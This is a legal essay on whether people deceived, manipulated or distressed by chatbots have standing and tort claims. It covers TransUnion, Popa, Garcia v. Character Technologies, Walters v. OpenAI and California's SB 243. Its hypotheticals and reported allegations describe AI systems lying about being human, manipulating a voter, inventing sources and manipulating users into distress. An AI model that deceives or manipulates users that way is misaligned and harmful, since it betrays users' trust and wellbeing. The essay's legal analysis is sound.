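Judge Jed Rakoff's opinion in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) recounts *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), in which a man sued a website over false information in its profile of him. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on the accuracy of consumer reports, gave him a right to sue. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the case proceed because he claimed a violation of his own rights and not just other people's. The Supreme Court answered that this made his injury particular to him but not necessarily concrete. To decide whether an intangible harm is concrete, judges should consider history and the judgment of Congress. But a plaintiff's injury is not automatically concrete when Congress has given him a right to sue.

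The Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) made history the main test of whether a harm is concrete enough to sue over. TransUnion, a US credit reporting agency, sold a service that checked people's names against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged many law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, a salesman told him after a credit check that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell it to him. His wife bought the car in her own name.

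Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such an alert. A jury found that TransUnion had willfully broken the law and awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit reduced the total from more than $60 million to about $40 million.

Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of these people, including Ramirez, to potential creditors during the seven months the case covered. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that these 1,853 had standing to sue over TransUnion's careless procedures and that the other 6,332 did not. The majority said that a plaintiff's harm must have a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized. For the 1,853, that traditional harm was damage to reputation from defamation. TransUnion objected that its reports had called people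 only a "potential match", which was literally true. The majority replied that the two harms need not match exactly, and that being labeled a potential terrorist is close enough to being labeled a terrorist.

Nobody outside the company had seen the alerts about the other 6,332 people. The majority compared these alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. Defamation has traditionally required that a statement reach a third person, so the majority reasoned that a false entry in an internal file does not harm the person it describes.

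These plaintiffs also argued that TransUnion might have sent out the alerts at any time. The majority accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction, a court order to prevent the harm. But TransUnion persuaded it that a risk alone cannot support a claim for damages. By this reasoning, a woman who gets home safely has no injury to sue over, even if a reckless driver was swerving across the road behind her. The majority added that many of the 6,332 would first learn of their "injury" when a check arrived in the mail.

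In a footnote, the majority left open whether emotional harm from knowing about a risk could be enough for standing. The 6,332 class members could not use this argument because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts.

Ramirez also complained that TransUnion had sent people their files without the alert and mentioned the possible match in a separate letter, which lacked a required summary of their rights. Only he had standing to make these claims, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened the letters, let alone found them confusing or upsetting. Failing to give people information in the required form was therefore not a concrete injury unless it affected them in some further way.

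Four justices dissented. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that TransUnion had sent out alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough if that was not. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. The plaintiffs had originally sought damages for a 46-month period. If TransUnion sent out alerts on the same share of the remaining people every seven months, it would have sent them out on about four in five of the class by the end of that period. The majority called a related argument serious but said the plaintiffs' lawyers should have proved which people it applied to.

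### Injury is separate from the merits

A ruling on standing does not decide whether the defendant broke the law. The 6,332 class members had already persuaded a jury that TransUnion violated their statutory rights, but they lost because they lacked standing. Conversely, a plaintiff with an obvious injury may have no valid legal claim. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports two arguments OpenAI made on the merits in the suit over the Florida State University shooting: that it could not have known the gunman's plans and that it had no duty to warn.

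A federal court that dismisses a case for lack of standing has not rejected the underlying claim, so the plaintiff may be able to bring it again in state court. A plaintiff who loses on the merits usually can't bring the same claim again.

Comparing a new harm with an old tort makes it harder to separate whether a plaintiff has standing from whether she should win. Rakoff notes that appeals courts use different tests. The Eleventh Circuit has checked whether the plaintiff's harm satisfies each element of the old tort, while the Third Circuit considers only whether it is the same kind of harm. Checking every element comes close to deciding whether the plaintiff would win a suit for the old tort, which she has not brought. The kind-of-harm test seems closer to *TransUnion*, where the Court accepted a misleading statement in place of a false one. Plaintiffs in that case lacked standing if the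 statement about them was not published, because a person's reputation suffers only if somebody else learns of the accusation.

### The three cases

| Case | Nearest traditional claim | What matches | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The lie caused her distress | Severe distress, and perhaps outrageous conduct |
| Persuasion | A voter's suit against an official who turned him away | Interference with a vote | Nobody prevented him from voting |
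| Invented sources | Misrepresentation | A false statement reached the user | For most users, any loss |

Fraud is a poor match for the companion case because the woman lost no money. Emotional distress is a better comparison. Her distress is milder than courts have usually required for that tort, but this is a difference of degree, and according to Rakoff, many courts require a match only in the kind of harm. She therefore has a reasonable argument in those courts and a much weaker one where judges check every element. The footnote in *TransUnion* mentions this comparison without endorsing it, so it does not settle the question.

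She can make this argument only after she discovers the lie. Before then, like the 6,332, she does not know that anything is wrong, so she has no distress. Having paid a subscription fee would help her establish standing, as it would help in a fraud claim, because federal courts generally accept even a small loss of money as a concrete injury.

The English case *Ashby v. White* (1703) is a close comparison to the undecided voter's case. An official refused to let a man vote, and the man eventually won damages even though his preferred candidates had been elected. This suggests that interference with a vote can be an injury whatever the result of the election. But the assistant only influenced how the undecided voter chose, and he was free to ignore it. If he sued because manipulation harms democracy, a court would probably say that the injury was not particular to him because every other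 citizen shared it.

In the invented-sources case, standing differs from user to user. A consultant who lost a client over a nonexistent article has a financial injury. A user who spent two minutes checking sources could claim lost time, which some federal courts accept as an injury, especially when it follows from another harm. A user who read a false citation and forgot it has no comparable injury. The false statement did reach her, unlike the one in the unsent letter, but a defamatory letter harms its subject by changing what other people think of him. An invented article about bridges damages nobody's reputation, and she cannot point to anything it led her to do.

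### Digital harms in the appeals courts since 2025

In *Popa*, Ashley Popa sued over a pet-supply website's use of Microsoft's Clarity. The software recorded visitors' clicks, mouse movements and some of what they typed, so that the store could replay their visits. She relied on a Pennsylvania wiretapping law and two privacy torts, intrusion into someone's private affairs and publicity about private facts. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that she had no standing because she had identified nothing embarrassing or otherwise private that the software had collected. Rakoff, who wrote the opinion, compared the software to a store clerk who watches shoppers to see which aisles are popular.

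Popa argued that anyone who sues under a law protecting privacy should have standing, and language in earlier Ninth Circuit decisions supported her. Rakoff rejected such a general rule. He wrote that the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, had only four separate privacy torts and "no free-roaming privacy right." A plaintiff must show that she personally suffered the kind of harm that one of those torts covers.

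The Third Circuit reached a similar result that month when it refused to revive claims that the retailer GameStop had used the same software to track its visitors, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Prevails In Privacy Battle Over 'Session Replay'*. Dempsey's *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing* describes the Ninth Circuit as slightly more restrictive than some other circuits. The Sixth Circuit had found standing in April 2025 for a man who alleged that a sports website disclosed to Facebook which videos he watched. Unlike Popa, he alleged that a company had passed personal information to an outsider, which is closer to the traditional harm of disclosure.

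Lower courts soon applied *Popa* to other kinds of tracking. In October 2025, a federal court in California dismissed a suit by readers of *Politico*'s website, who alleged that the site had collected their device types, browser types and "device fingerprints". Inside Privacy's *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim* reports that the court again found nothing embarrassing or private in this information. In *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, the law professor Eric Goldman expects most or all such suits in the Ninth Circuit to fail. He thinks that plaintiffs might succeed if the tracking led to a further harm such as identity theft, but that they will rarely have evidence of such harm when they file.

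A companion app's records are far more sensitive than a list of pet supplies. If the company showed strangers what the woman had confided, her injury would closely resemble the traditional harm of disclosure of private facts. But *Popa* helps her less if the company kept her secrets and she objects only to the lie.

No federal court appears to have decided whether someone has standing merely because a chatbot deceived or manipulated them. Many of the best-known suits over chatbot output allege physical injury, so they do not raise the issue. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, for example, describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice caused him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

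In the closest ruling, from 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which accused OpenAI of removing copyright information from their articles before training its models on them. The judge found no concrete harm because the publishers had not shown that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles without that information. The alleged violation had stayed inside the company, as it had for the 6,332 class members in TransUnion v. Ramirez whose credit files were not sent to third parties. A chatbot's lie is different because it has already reached the user.

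Even if some deceived users have standing, they may find it difficult to sue together. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a decision in which a federal court in California relied on *Popa* to refuse to certify a class of people suing under the state's privacy law, because the court would have had to examine whether each member had suffered a concrete injury. The same problem would arise for users of a companion app, since some would be distressed to learn the truth and others would have already guessed it.

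### State courts and fixed damages

Article III limits only federal courts. In a footnote to his *TransUnion* dissent, Thomas wrote that state courts can hear some of the cases that federal courts now have to turn away, even when the plaintiff relies on a federal law. He suggested that TransUnion's victory might prove "pyrrhic", because companies would face the same class actions in state courts and could not move them to federal ones. A company that tries to move such a case has to argue that the plaintiff has a concrete injury, though defendants would usually prefer to argue the opposite.

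State courts have their own rules on who can sue, and some resemble the federal ones. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), a California appeals court rejected a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because the plaintiff had shown no concrete injury. Later California decisions have allowed suits under other consumer laws without a concrete injury, so whether a plaintiff needs one depends largely on the wording of the statute.

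A legislature can also fix an amount of damages, so that a plaintiff does not have to prove how much she lost. Fixed damages do not give her standing in federal court, as *TransUnion* shows, but they can make a state suit worthwhile. Illinois's biometric privacy law fixes damages and does not require proof of an actual injury.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, lets people recover damages without putting a dollar value on their distress, but they must still show that they were injured. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires an operator to give clear notice that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Someone who "suffers injury in fact" because of a violation can seek an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of her actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

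*Companion Chatbots* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, says that the phrase mirrors the Article III requirement. According to the committee, a user could not sue merely because a chatbot failed to display the notice, but might have a claim if the violation worsened a mental health condition or caused self-harm or "a diagnosable emotional or psychological injury". The woman in the companion case is upset but not ill, so these examples do not cover her.

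She could answer that they are only examples, and that federal courts recognize some intangible injuries without a diagnosis. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property, but SB 243 doesn't require the loss of money or property. The $1,000 minimum also helps her argument. The committee assumed that almost any successful plaintiff would have actual damages above $1,000. If so, the minimum would rarely matter, whereas it would help someone whose distress is real but hard to value in dollars. A company would reply that the minimum only saves seriously injured people from disputes over the amount of their damages. Her claim is therefore arguable, but a user who never discovers the lie probably has no claim.

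If she has a claim, its value depends on what counts as a violation, which the law does not define. A court that treated the missing notice as a single violation would award her at least $1,000. If it counted each day of conversation over six months as a separate violation, she could receive about $180,000.

California added further protections for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, which limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires safety plans (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The July version of the bill let minors sue only if they suffered "actual harm" and set no minimum damages, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional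 one. The committee's summary lists no actual-harm requirement for these penalties.

### Whether the requirement is justified

The Supreme Court majority defended the concrete-injury requirement as part of the separation of powers. If a factory in Maine illegally pollutes a neighbor's land, the neighbor can sue, but a person in Hawaii whom the pollution never affects cannot, even if Congress passes a law allowing it. Without this limit, the majority argued, Congress could let almost anyone sue almost any company for breaking almost any federal law. In the majority's view, the executive branch should decide which violations to pursue because, unlike private plaintiffs and their lawyers, it answers to voters.

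The requirement also limits mass claims. If only the 1,853 people with standing in *TransUnion* kept the awards the Ninth Circuit had approved, the company would owe about $9 million instead of $40 million. The difference could be much larger for a chatbot, since a fixed award of a few hundred dollars for each of ten million users adds up to billions.

Thomas argued that the majority misread the history. In the early United States, a person suing over a violation of her own private rights, such as a trespass on her land, generally did not have to prove any damage. Only someone suing over a duty owed to the whole community had to show that she had been harmed herself. The first Congress applied the same principle to new rights in 1790, when it let copyright holders collect fixed damages without proving a financial loss. The Supreme Court did not introduce "injury in fact" until 1970. Thomas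 reasoned that TransUnion owed each consumer a duty to handle their file carefully, so breaking that duty was enough to let the consumer sue.

He also doubted that judges could decide which intangible harms are real without making policy. The Court had said that a person who can no longer observe an animal species has an injury, even if her interest in it is purely aesthetic. It is hard to see why that loss is more concrete than finding oneself on a list of possible terrorists. Kagan agreed with most of this but thought that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury. In her view, courts should defer to Congress about what causes harm, except in highly unusual cases.

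The separation-of-powers argument is weaker when a plaintiff sues under a state law, as Popa did. The president does not enforce Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, so her suit took no decision away from him. The argument is stronger against Thomas's distinction between private rights and public duties, because Congress can turn a public duty into a private right by changing a few words. The majority imagined a law giving every American an individual right to clean air and $100 from any company that pollutes anywhere. Congress could similarly give every user of an AI assistant an individual right to real sources.

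Large awards are a problem, but the standing requirement is a crude way to limit them. It denies even a token payment to a user who cannot show a traditional kind of harm, but lets other users seek very large sums. Congress can limit the amounts directly. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, for example, caps fixed damages in a class action at $500,000 or 1 percent of the debt collector's net worth, whichever is less. A similar cap in a chatbot law would protect companies from ruinous awards without requiring judges to match the harm from a chatbot's false statement to one recognized in the 18th century.

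## Distress, dignity and reputation in tort law

A plaintiff who establishes standing still needs a legal claim, and for most harms from chatbots that claim is a tort under state law. English and American courts have long awarded money for some injuries that are neither physical nor financial. Because these plaintiffs often have no medical bills or lost wages to show, each tort limits claims in some other way.

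| Tort | What limits claims | Difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct and severe distress | Most lies are not outrageous |
| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | Physical impact, physical danger or a special relationship | A conversation rarely puts anyone in physical danger |
| Defamation | A false and damaging statement about the plaintiff that reaches someone else, and usually some fault | The reader may know that chatbots invent things |
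| Battery | Intentional contact that is harmful or offensive | A chatbot touches nobody |
| Privacy torts | Usually, conduct that a reasonable person would find highly offensive | They cover spying and exposure better than lying |

### Distress caused on purpose or by carelessness

Most US states follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* on intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly causes more distress than a reasonable person could endure. Insults and everyday lies do not qualify, but a cruel enough lie can. In the English case *Wilkinson v. Downton* (1897), a man told a pub landlord's wife, as a joke, that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. The shock made her seriously ill, and she won £100 in damages.

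The woman in the companion case has a reasonable argument that the company behaved outrageously if it told its chatbot to claim to be human. Under the *Restatement*, conduct can become outrageous because the defendant knows that the victim is especially vulnerable, and a company that markets an app to lonely people knows this about many of its users. She will have more difficulty showing that her distress is severe, because she is upset but not ill.

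If the company tried to prevent the lie and failed, she would have to rely on negligence, where the rules are stricter. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains that people have a duty to avoid carelessly causing distress only in narrow circumstances, such as when a bystander sees a close relative killed or when the defendant's carelessness puts the plaintiff herself in physical danger. Courts also recognize this duty in a few special relationships, such as the one between a mortician and a dead person's family, but they have rarely recognized it between a manufacturer and a consumer.

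One of his examples, *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), resembles the companion case. A New Jersey restaurant served food containing meat to vegetarians, who were distressed when they found out. The court held that the restaurant had no duty to protect them from that distress and rejected their product liability claim, but it let them pursue a claim that the restaurant had broken an express promise about the food. The woman in the companion case also received something other than what she had been told, but she may have trouble showing that the chatbot's words were a promise by the company.

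### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the best-known ruling on distress from a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app, mostly ones from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that he became addicted, fell in love with one of the characters and messaged it moments before his death. She also alleged that many of the app's characters insist they are real people when asked.

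On May 20, 2025, the judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and did not allow her to amend it. The judge reasoned that outrageous conduct under Florida law typically involves offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's conversations took place through electronic devices. The judge added that even if the conduct was outrageous, the companies had directed it at Sewell and not at Garcia, his mother, who was not present and did not know what the app was like.

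The companion user would not have the second problem, because the chatbot lied to her directly. But a strict requirement of physical contact would defeat nearly every such claim involving a chatbot. The *Restatement* has no such requirement, and the man in *Wilkinson* caused harm with words alone, so courts in other states have good reason not to adopt Florida's rule. The rule that a relative must be present also suits street accidents much better than chatbots, since people usually talk to chatbots alone.

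All of Garcia's other claims against the companies went forward. At that stage the judge had to assume that her allegations were true, so the order established only that they could support a claim. Three of the rulings are relevant to intangible harm:

- **Product liability:** The app counts as a product so far as a claim concerns its design, but not so far as it concerns the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia's complaints about design included human mannerisms and the lack of an age check.
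- **Consumer protection:** Garcia had adequately alleged that the characters' claims to be real were deceptive and that Sewell believed them. She had not specifically alleged that he believed the app's "therapists" had licenses.
- **Unjust enrichment:** This claim seeks to recover what the defendant gained unfairly. The companies had received subscription fees and allegedly Sewell's personal data, and the judge was not ready to say that access to the app was adequate payment for them.

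The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a language model. In the companion case, the sentence "I am human" is expression, but the lack of a notice telling users they are talking to a machine is part of the design. An instruction to stay in character whatever the user asks is arguably part of the design too, although it affects only what the chatbot writes. The invented sources raise the same issue. A user would do better to argue that the assistant lacks a step for checking citations than that a particular citation is false.

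The consumer protection ruling concerns almost the same lie as the companion case, but the Florida statute requires actual damages. Sewell had paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, while the woman in the companion case paid nothing. Unjust enrichment might suit her better because it depends on the company's gain rather than her loss. She confided in the company's product for months, and the company may have used what she said to train its models. The company would answer that she received conversation in return.

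No appeals court reviewed the order. A filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) notes that some of the settled suits concerned psychological harms other than suicide. The settlements therefore also removed a chance for courts to rule on those harms.

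### Suits over mental harm without a death

Newer suits may provide another chance. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy organization, announced that it had filed three suits against OpenAI in a California state court. One concerns the suicide of a 15-year-old. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are alive and allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused "AI-induced psychosis", from which they are recovering. Their lawyers say ChatGPT exploited Hill's longing to communicate with a dead loved one and Works's wish for a reliable source of information. The lawyers expect the suits to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

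These are the plaintiffs' allegations. If Hill and Works can prove them, they will have an easier time than the woman in the companion case, because psychosis is a serious illness that a doctor can diagnose. They would still have to show that ChatGPT caused the psychosis, and that a duty to avoid such harm exists when nobody was in physical danger. A ruling for them would therefore help people whom a chatbot has made ill, but might do little for people it has only deceived and upset.

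### Damages without a measured loss

Courts can award three kinds of damages without measuring what the plaintiff lost. Nominal damages, often $1, record that the defendant violated the plaintiff's rights. Presumed damages compensate for a loss the court assumes occurred. Punitive damages punish especially bad conduct and discourage others from repeating it.

*Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997) shows that a plaintiff who receives only nominal damages can still be awarded large punitive damages. A company delivered a mobile home by hauling it across an elderly couple's snow-covered field after they had refused permission, but it damaged nothing. A Wisconsin jury awarded the couple $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the state's supreme court upheld both. The US Supreme Court has since said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but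 it allows more when a particularly bad act causes only a small financial loss.

Battery protects a person's dignity in a similar way. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel* (1967), a hotel employee snatched a plate from a Black guest's hand and shouted that the hotel would not serve him. The guest was not physically hurt, and the employee touched only the plate, but the Texas Supreme Court approved $400 for his humiliation and $500 in punitive damages.

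Plaintiffs can win nominal damages, such as $1, for trespass or battery because the violation itself completes the tort. Negligence and fraud generally require a loss, so a plaintiff without one usually recovers nothing. A homeowner can therefore sue a stranger who spent an hour in her living room without permission, even if he did no harm, but no equivalent tort covers a company whose chatbot was falsely presented as her friend for six months. Legislators can create one. Some privacy statutes set fixed damages, which serve much the same purpose as nominal damages but are larger.

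Courts developed presumed damages mainly for defamation. People who avoid a man because of a rumor seldom tell him why, so he may be unable to prove the harm it caused. For some statements, such as an accusation of crime, the traditional rule lets a jury estimate the damage without specific evidence.

The US Supreme Court has limited this rule to protect free speech. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a plaintiff defamed on a matter of public concern can receive presumed or punitive damages only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Without that proof, the plaintiff must show actual injury, which can include humiliation and mental anguish. The older rule can still apply to private matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that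 a builder was bankrupt, and the Court upheld $50,000 in presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. A chatbot's false answer about a private person's finances might reach only a handful of people and still do serious damage.

### Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google

A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made up the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court, which ruled for the company in May 2025 without a trial.

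In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) identifies three independent grounds for the decision. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. He knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up, it had repeatedly shown him warnings, and the lawsuit he asked about was more recent than its training data.

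The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would produce falsehoods. The judge replied that this standard would make a company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had presented no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, and he did not try to rebut OpenAI's expert, who said the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors.

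Finally, Walters could not recover damages. Damages would ordinarily have been presumed because ChatGPT's answer accused him of a crime. But he admitted at his deposition that the answer had not harmed him, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that this admission rebutted the presumption. He also could not get punitive damages, because Georgia law required him to ask for a correction or retraction first and he had not.

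Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He adds that suits over a chatbot's falsehoods have no future if warnings about errors are always enough to defeat them. The facts suggest a narrower reading, because Riehl was an experienced user who checked the answer and told the court he did not believe it. A rental applicant would have a much better case if a landlord asked a chatbot about them, believed a false answer and rented to someone else.

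Some plaintiffs say they can prove a loss. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that it lost customers because Google's AI showed people a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Because the alleged loss is financial, the case does not raise the hardest questions about intangible harm.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on July 24 to dismiss a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He alleges that Bard, a predecessor of Google's Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. The ruling is consistent with *Walters* because Adams had to assume the allegations were true, while the *Walters* court had evidence to consider. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents. According to Fox News'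 *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google* (2026), the ruling allows his emotional distress claims to proceed to discovery. He is presumably seeking compensation for that distress as part of his defamation damages.

Starbuck's unusual theory of actual malice, which Calvert (2026) discusses in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. He says that the chatbot told him so. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule out, before discovery, that the system "can review and understand its own programming". The theory depends on trusting the chatbot's account of itself even though its claims about Starbuck were unreliable. A model can generate a false account of its training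 as easily as a false accusation of a crime, so Google's internal documents would be much better evidence.

### One liability rule or several

Scholars disagree about how far one rule can cover all these cases. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue for different rules for different uses of AI and types of harm. Depending on the setting, courts would apply negligence, product liability or strict liability, or legislatures would write new rules. The torts they would use include invasion of privacy and defamation. They think courts can often avoid having to see inside a model by judging the company's conduct, the product's design or the outcome. That approach works better for a private person's defamation claim than for a public figure's, because a public figure must prove actual malice, which depends on what somebody at the company knew.

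Ramakrishnan would make negligence the main rule because a foundation model (a general-purpose model, the kind behind most chatbots) can do so many things. The same assistant may serve as both a search engine and a confidant. He also argues that product liability does not cover stolen models or models that a company uses only internally. That gap matters less for the harms discussed here, since most people use chatbots as commercial products.

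He also rejects treating a model as an employee whose wrongs the company must answer for, and would ask instead whether the company itself took reasonable care. In his example, a user tells one model that she is suicidal, and a week later asks a different model on the same website about tall buildings nearby. The second model did nothing careless given the information it had, but the company could have connected the two conversations.

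Ramakrishnan admits that existing negligence law leaves what he calls a "remedial black hole". If a careless developer releases a chatbot that has sexualized conversations with a child and causes the child severe distress, the child may have no negligence claim, because none of the narrow categories applies. He proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to release systems whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them.

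He gives several reasons for this duty. Many developers have promised governments to guard against such behavior, and people who deal with a model often depend on its developer's care. The developer also made the system that misbehaved, so its connection to the system is closer than an employer's to an employee. He points out that courts have created new torts before, including for privacy and emotional distress, when existing torts no longer matched what most people regarded as wrong.

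In the companion case, the woman would no longer need to prove that the company meant to hurt her. She would still have to prove that the conduct was outrageous and her distress severe, because a person who lied to her in the same way would be liable for distress only under those conditions. The new duty would not cover the contented voter or most readers of an invented source, since no existing tort clearly protects them from a human who does the same.

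Another of his proposals, which could have changed the outcome of *Walters*, would let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, without other evidence of what the company did wrong. An invented accusation of embezzlement might count as such a malfunction. The Georgia judge's warning about strict liability applies here, because even a very careful company cannot yet prevent every false statement. One answer is that the jury could still find that the company was careful. The company would have to explain its precautions, which it knows far more about than the plaintiff does.

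Two other scholars focus on companion apps. Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, favors product liability. She argues that a court could treat a companion as defective if its maker designed it to maximize engagement and encourage dependence, and that companies should at least warn vulnerable users. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* reports law professor Clare Huntington's view that neither product law nor service law fits, because a companion is a new kind of relationship. She would borrow from family law and ask, for example, whether users can detach. She also thinks attachment to chatbots is a bigger danger than mistaking them for humans. If she is right, a companion that discloses it is an AI could do much of the same harm as one that claims to be human.

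### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle some of these disagreements by statute. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and some of the businesses and people that use their systems. Its definition of harm includes:

- damage to property other than the AI system itself;
- physical injury, illness or death;
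- financial or reputational injury; and
- mental anguish, emotional distress, or "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

Ordinary product liability is much narrower. The *Restatement* rule that Florida and many other states follow covers physical harm to people and property, and courts rarely allow a claim for distress alone. The bill would also make every AI system a product, so courts would no longer have to distinguish a system's design from its expression before applying product law. The bill covers products that a company distributes as well as those it sells, so it should cover a free companion app.

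A plaintiff would still have to prove that the harm resulted from the developer's wrongdoing or from a defect. She could show that the developer took too little care over the design or the warnings, that the product did not perform as expressly promised, or that it was defective and unreasonably dangerous. For most design claims, she must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That should be easy in the companion case, where the alternative is a chatbot that discloses that it is a machine.

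How severe her distress must be depends on whether "highly offensive" in the definition applies only to distortion of behavior or to the whole phrase. On the first reading, any emotional distress counts as harm, including hers. On the second, only the worst cases count. The first reading is more natural, because distress is not something that offends people. It would also let a user sue over very minor distress if the design was careless, because the bill sets no minimum.

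The phrase "highly offensive to a reasonable person" comes from privacy law, where it excludes trivial intrusions. The voter could argue that using guilt and a false deadline to change someone's vote is highly offensive, whether or not he likes the result. He would still have to prove that the assistant's design caused him to vote differently. The bill sends these claims to federal court, where a statute cannot create standing on its own. A judge might therefore find that a voter who is happy with the result has no concrete injury. Most users of the invented sources would have no claim, because the bill's list of harms does not include false beliefs.

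Three other provisions of the bill would help users. A company could not use its terms of service to waive users' rights or rule out a particular court or procedure. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the suit came afterwards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. People would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which suits a deception that lasts for months.

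Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article still lists it as a proposal. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though a member could introduce it again.

### Faked and unlimited claims

Judges have worried about claims for distress for more than a century. In *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway* (1896), a team of horses nearly ran down a pregnant woman in New York, and she miscarried from the fright. The state's highest court rejected her claim because the horses had not touched her. It feared a flood of lawsuits over injuries that people could easily fake.

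The same court overruled *Mitchell* in *Battalla v. State* (1961), a case about a child whom an employee had failed to secure in a ski lift. It reasoned that the risk of fraud was a reason to examine the evidence carefully but did not justify rejecting honest claims. People can exaggerate back pain too, but courts let juries decide whether to believe them. A chatbot case may be easier to check than most, because the transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and how the user responded at the time.

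The fear of unlimited claims is a stronger objection to liability for chatbots than it was to liability for runaway horses, because one bad instruction can affect every user of an app rather than a few people. Suppose a companion app deceives a million people. If each could claim $1,000 for any distress, the company would owe $1 billion. If only the 5,000 with severe distress could claim, and each received $50,000, it would owe $250 million. The total would fall by three-quarters, and the worst-affected users would each receive 50 times as much.

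Other limits are harder to defend. In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a car hit a boy whose mother was nearby but did not see or hear the accident. She ran to the scene and found him bloody and unconscious. The California Supreme Court denied her claim for distress because she had not been present when the accident happened. The court wanted a clear rule to limit liability, but her distress was no less real than that of a mother who heard the crash without seeing it.

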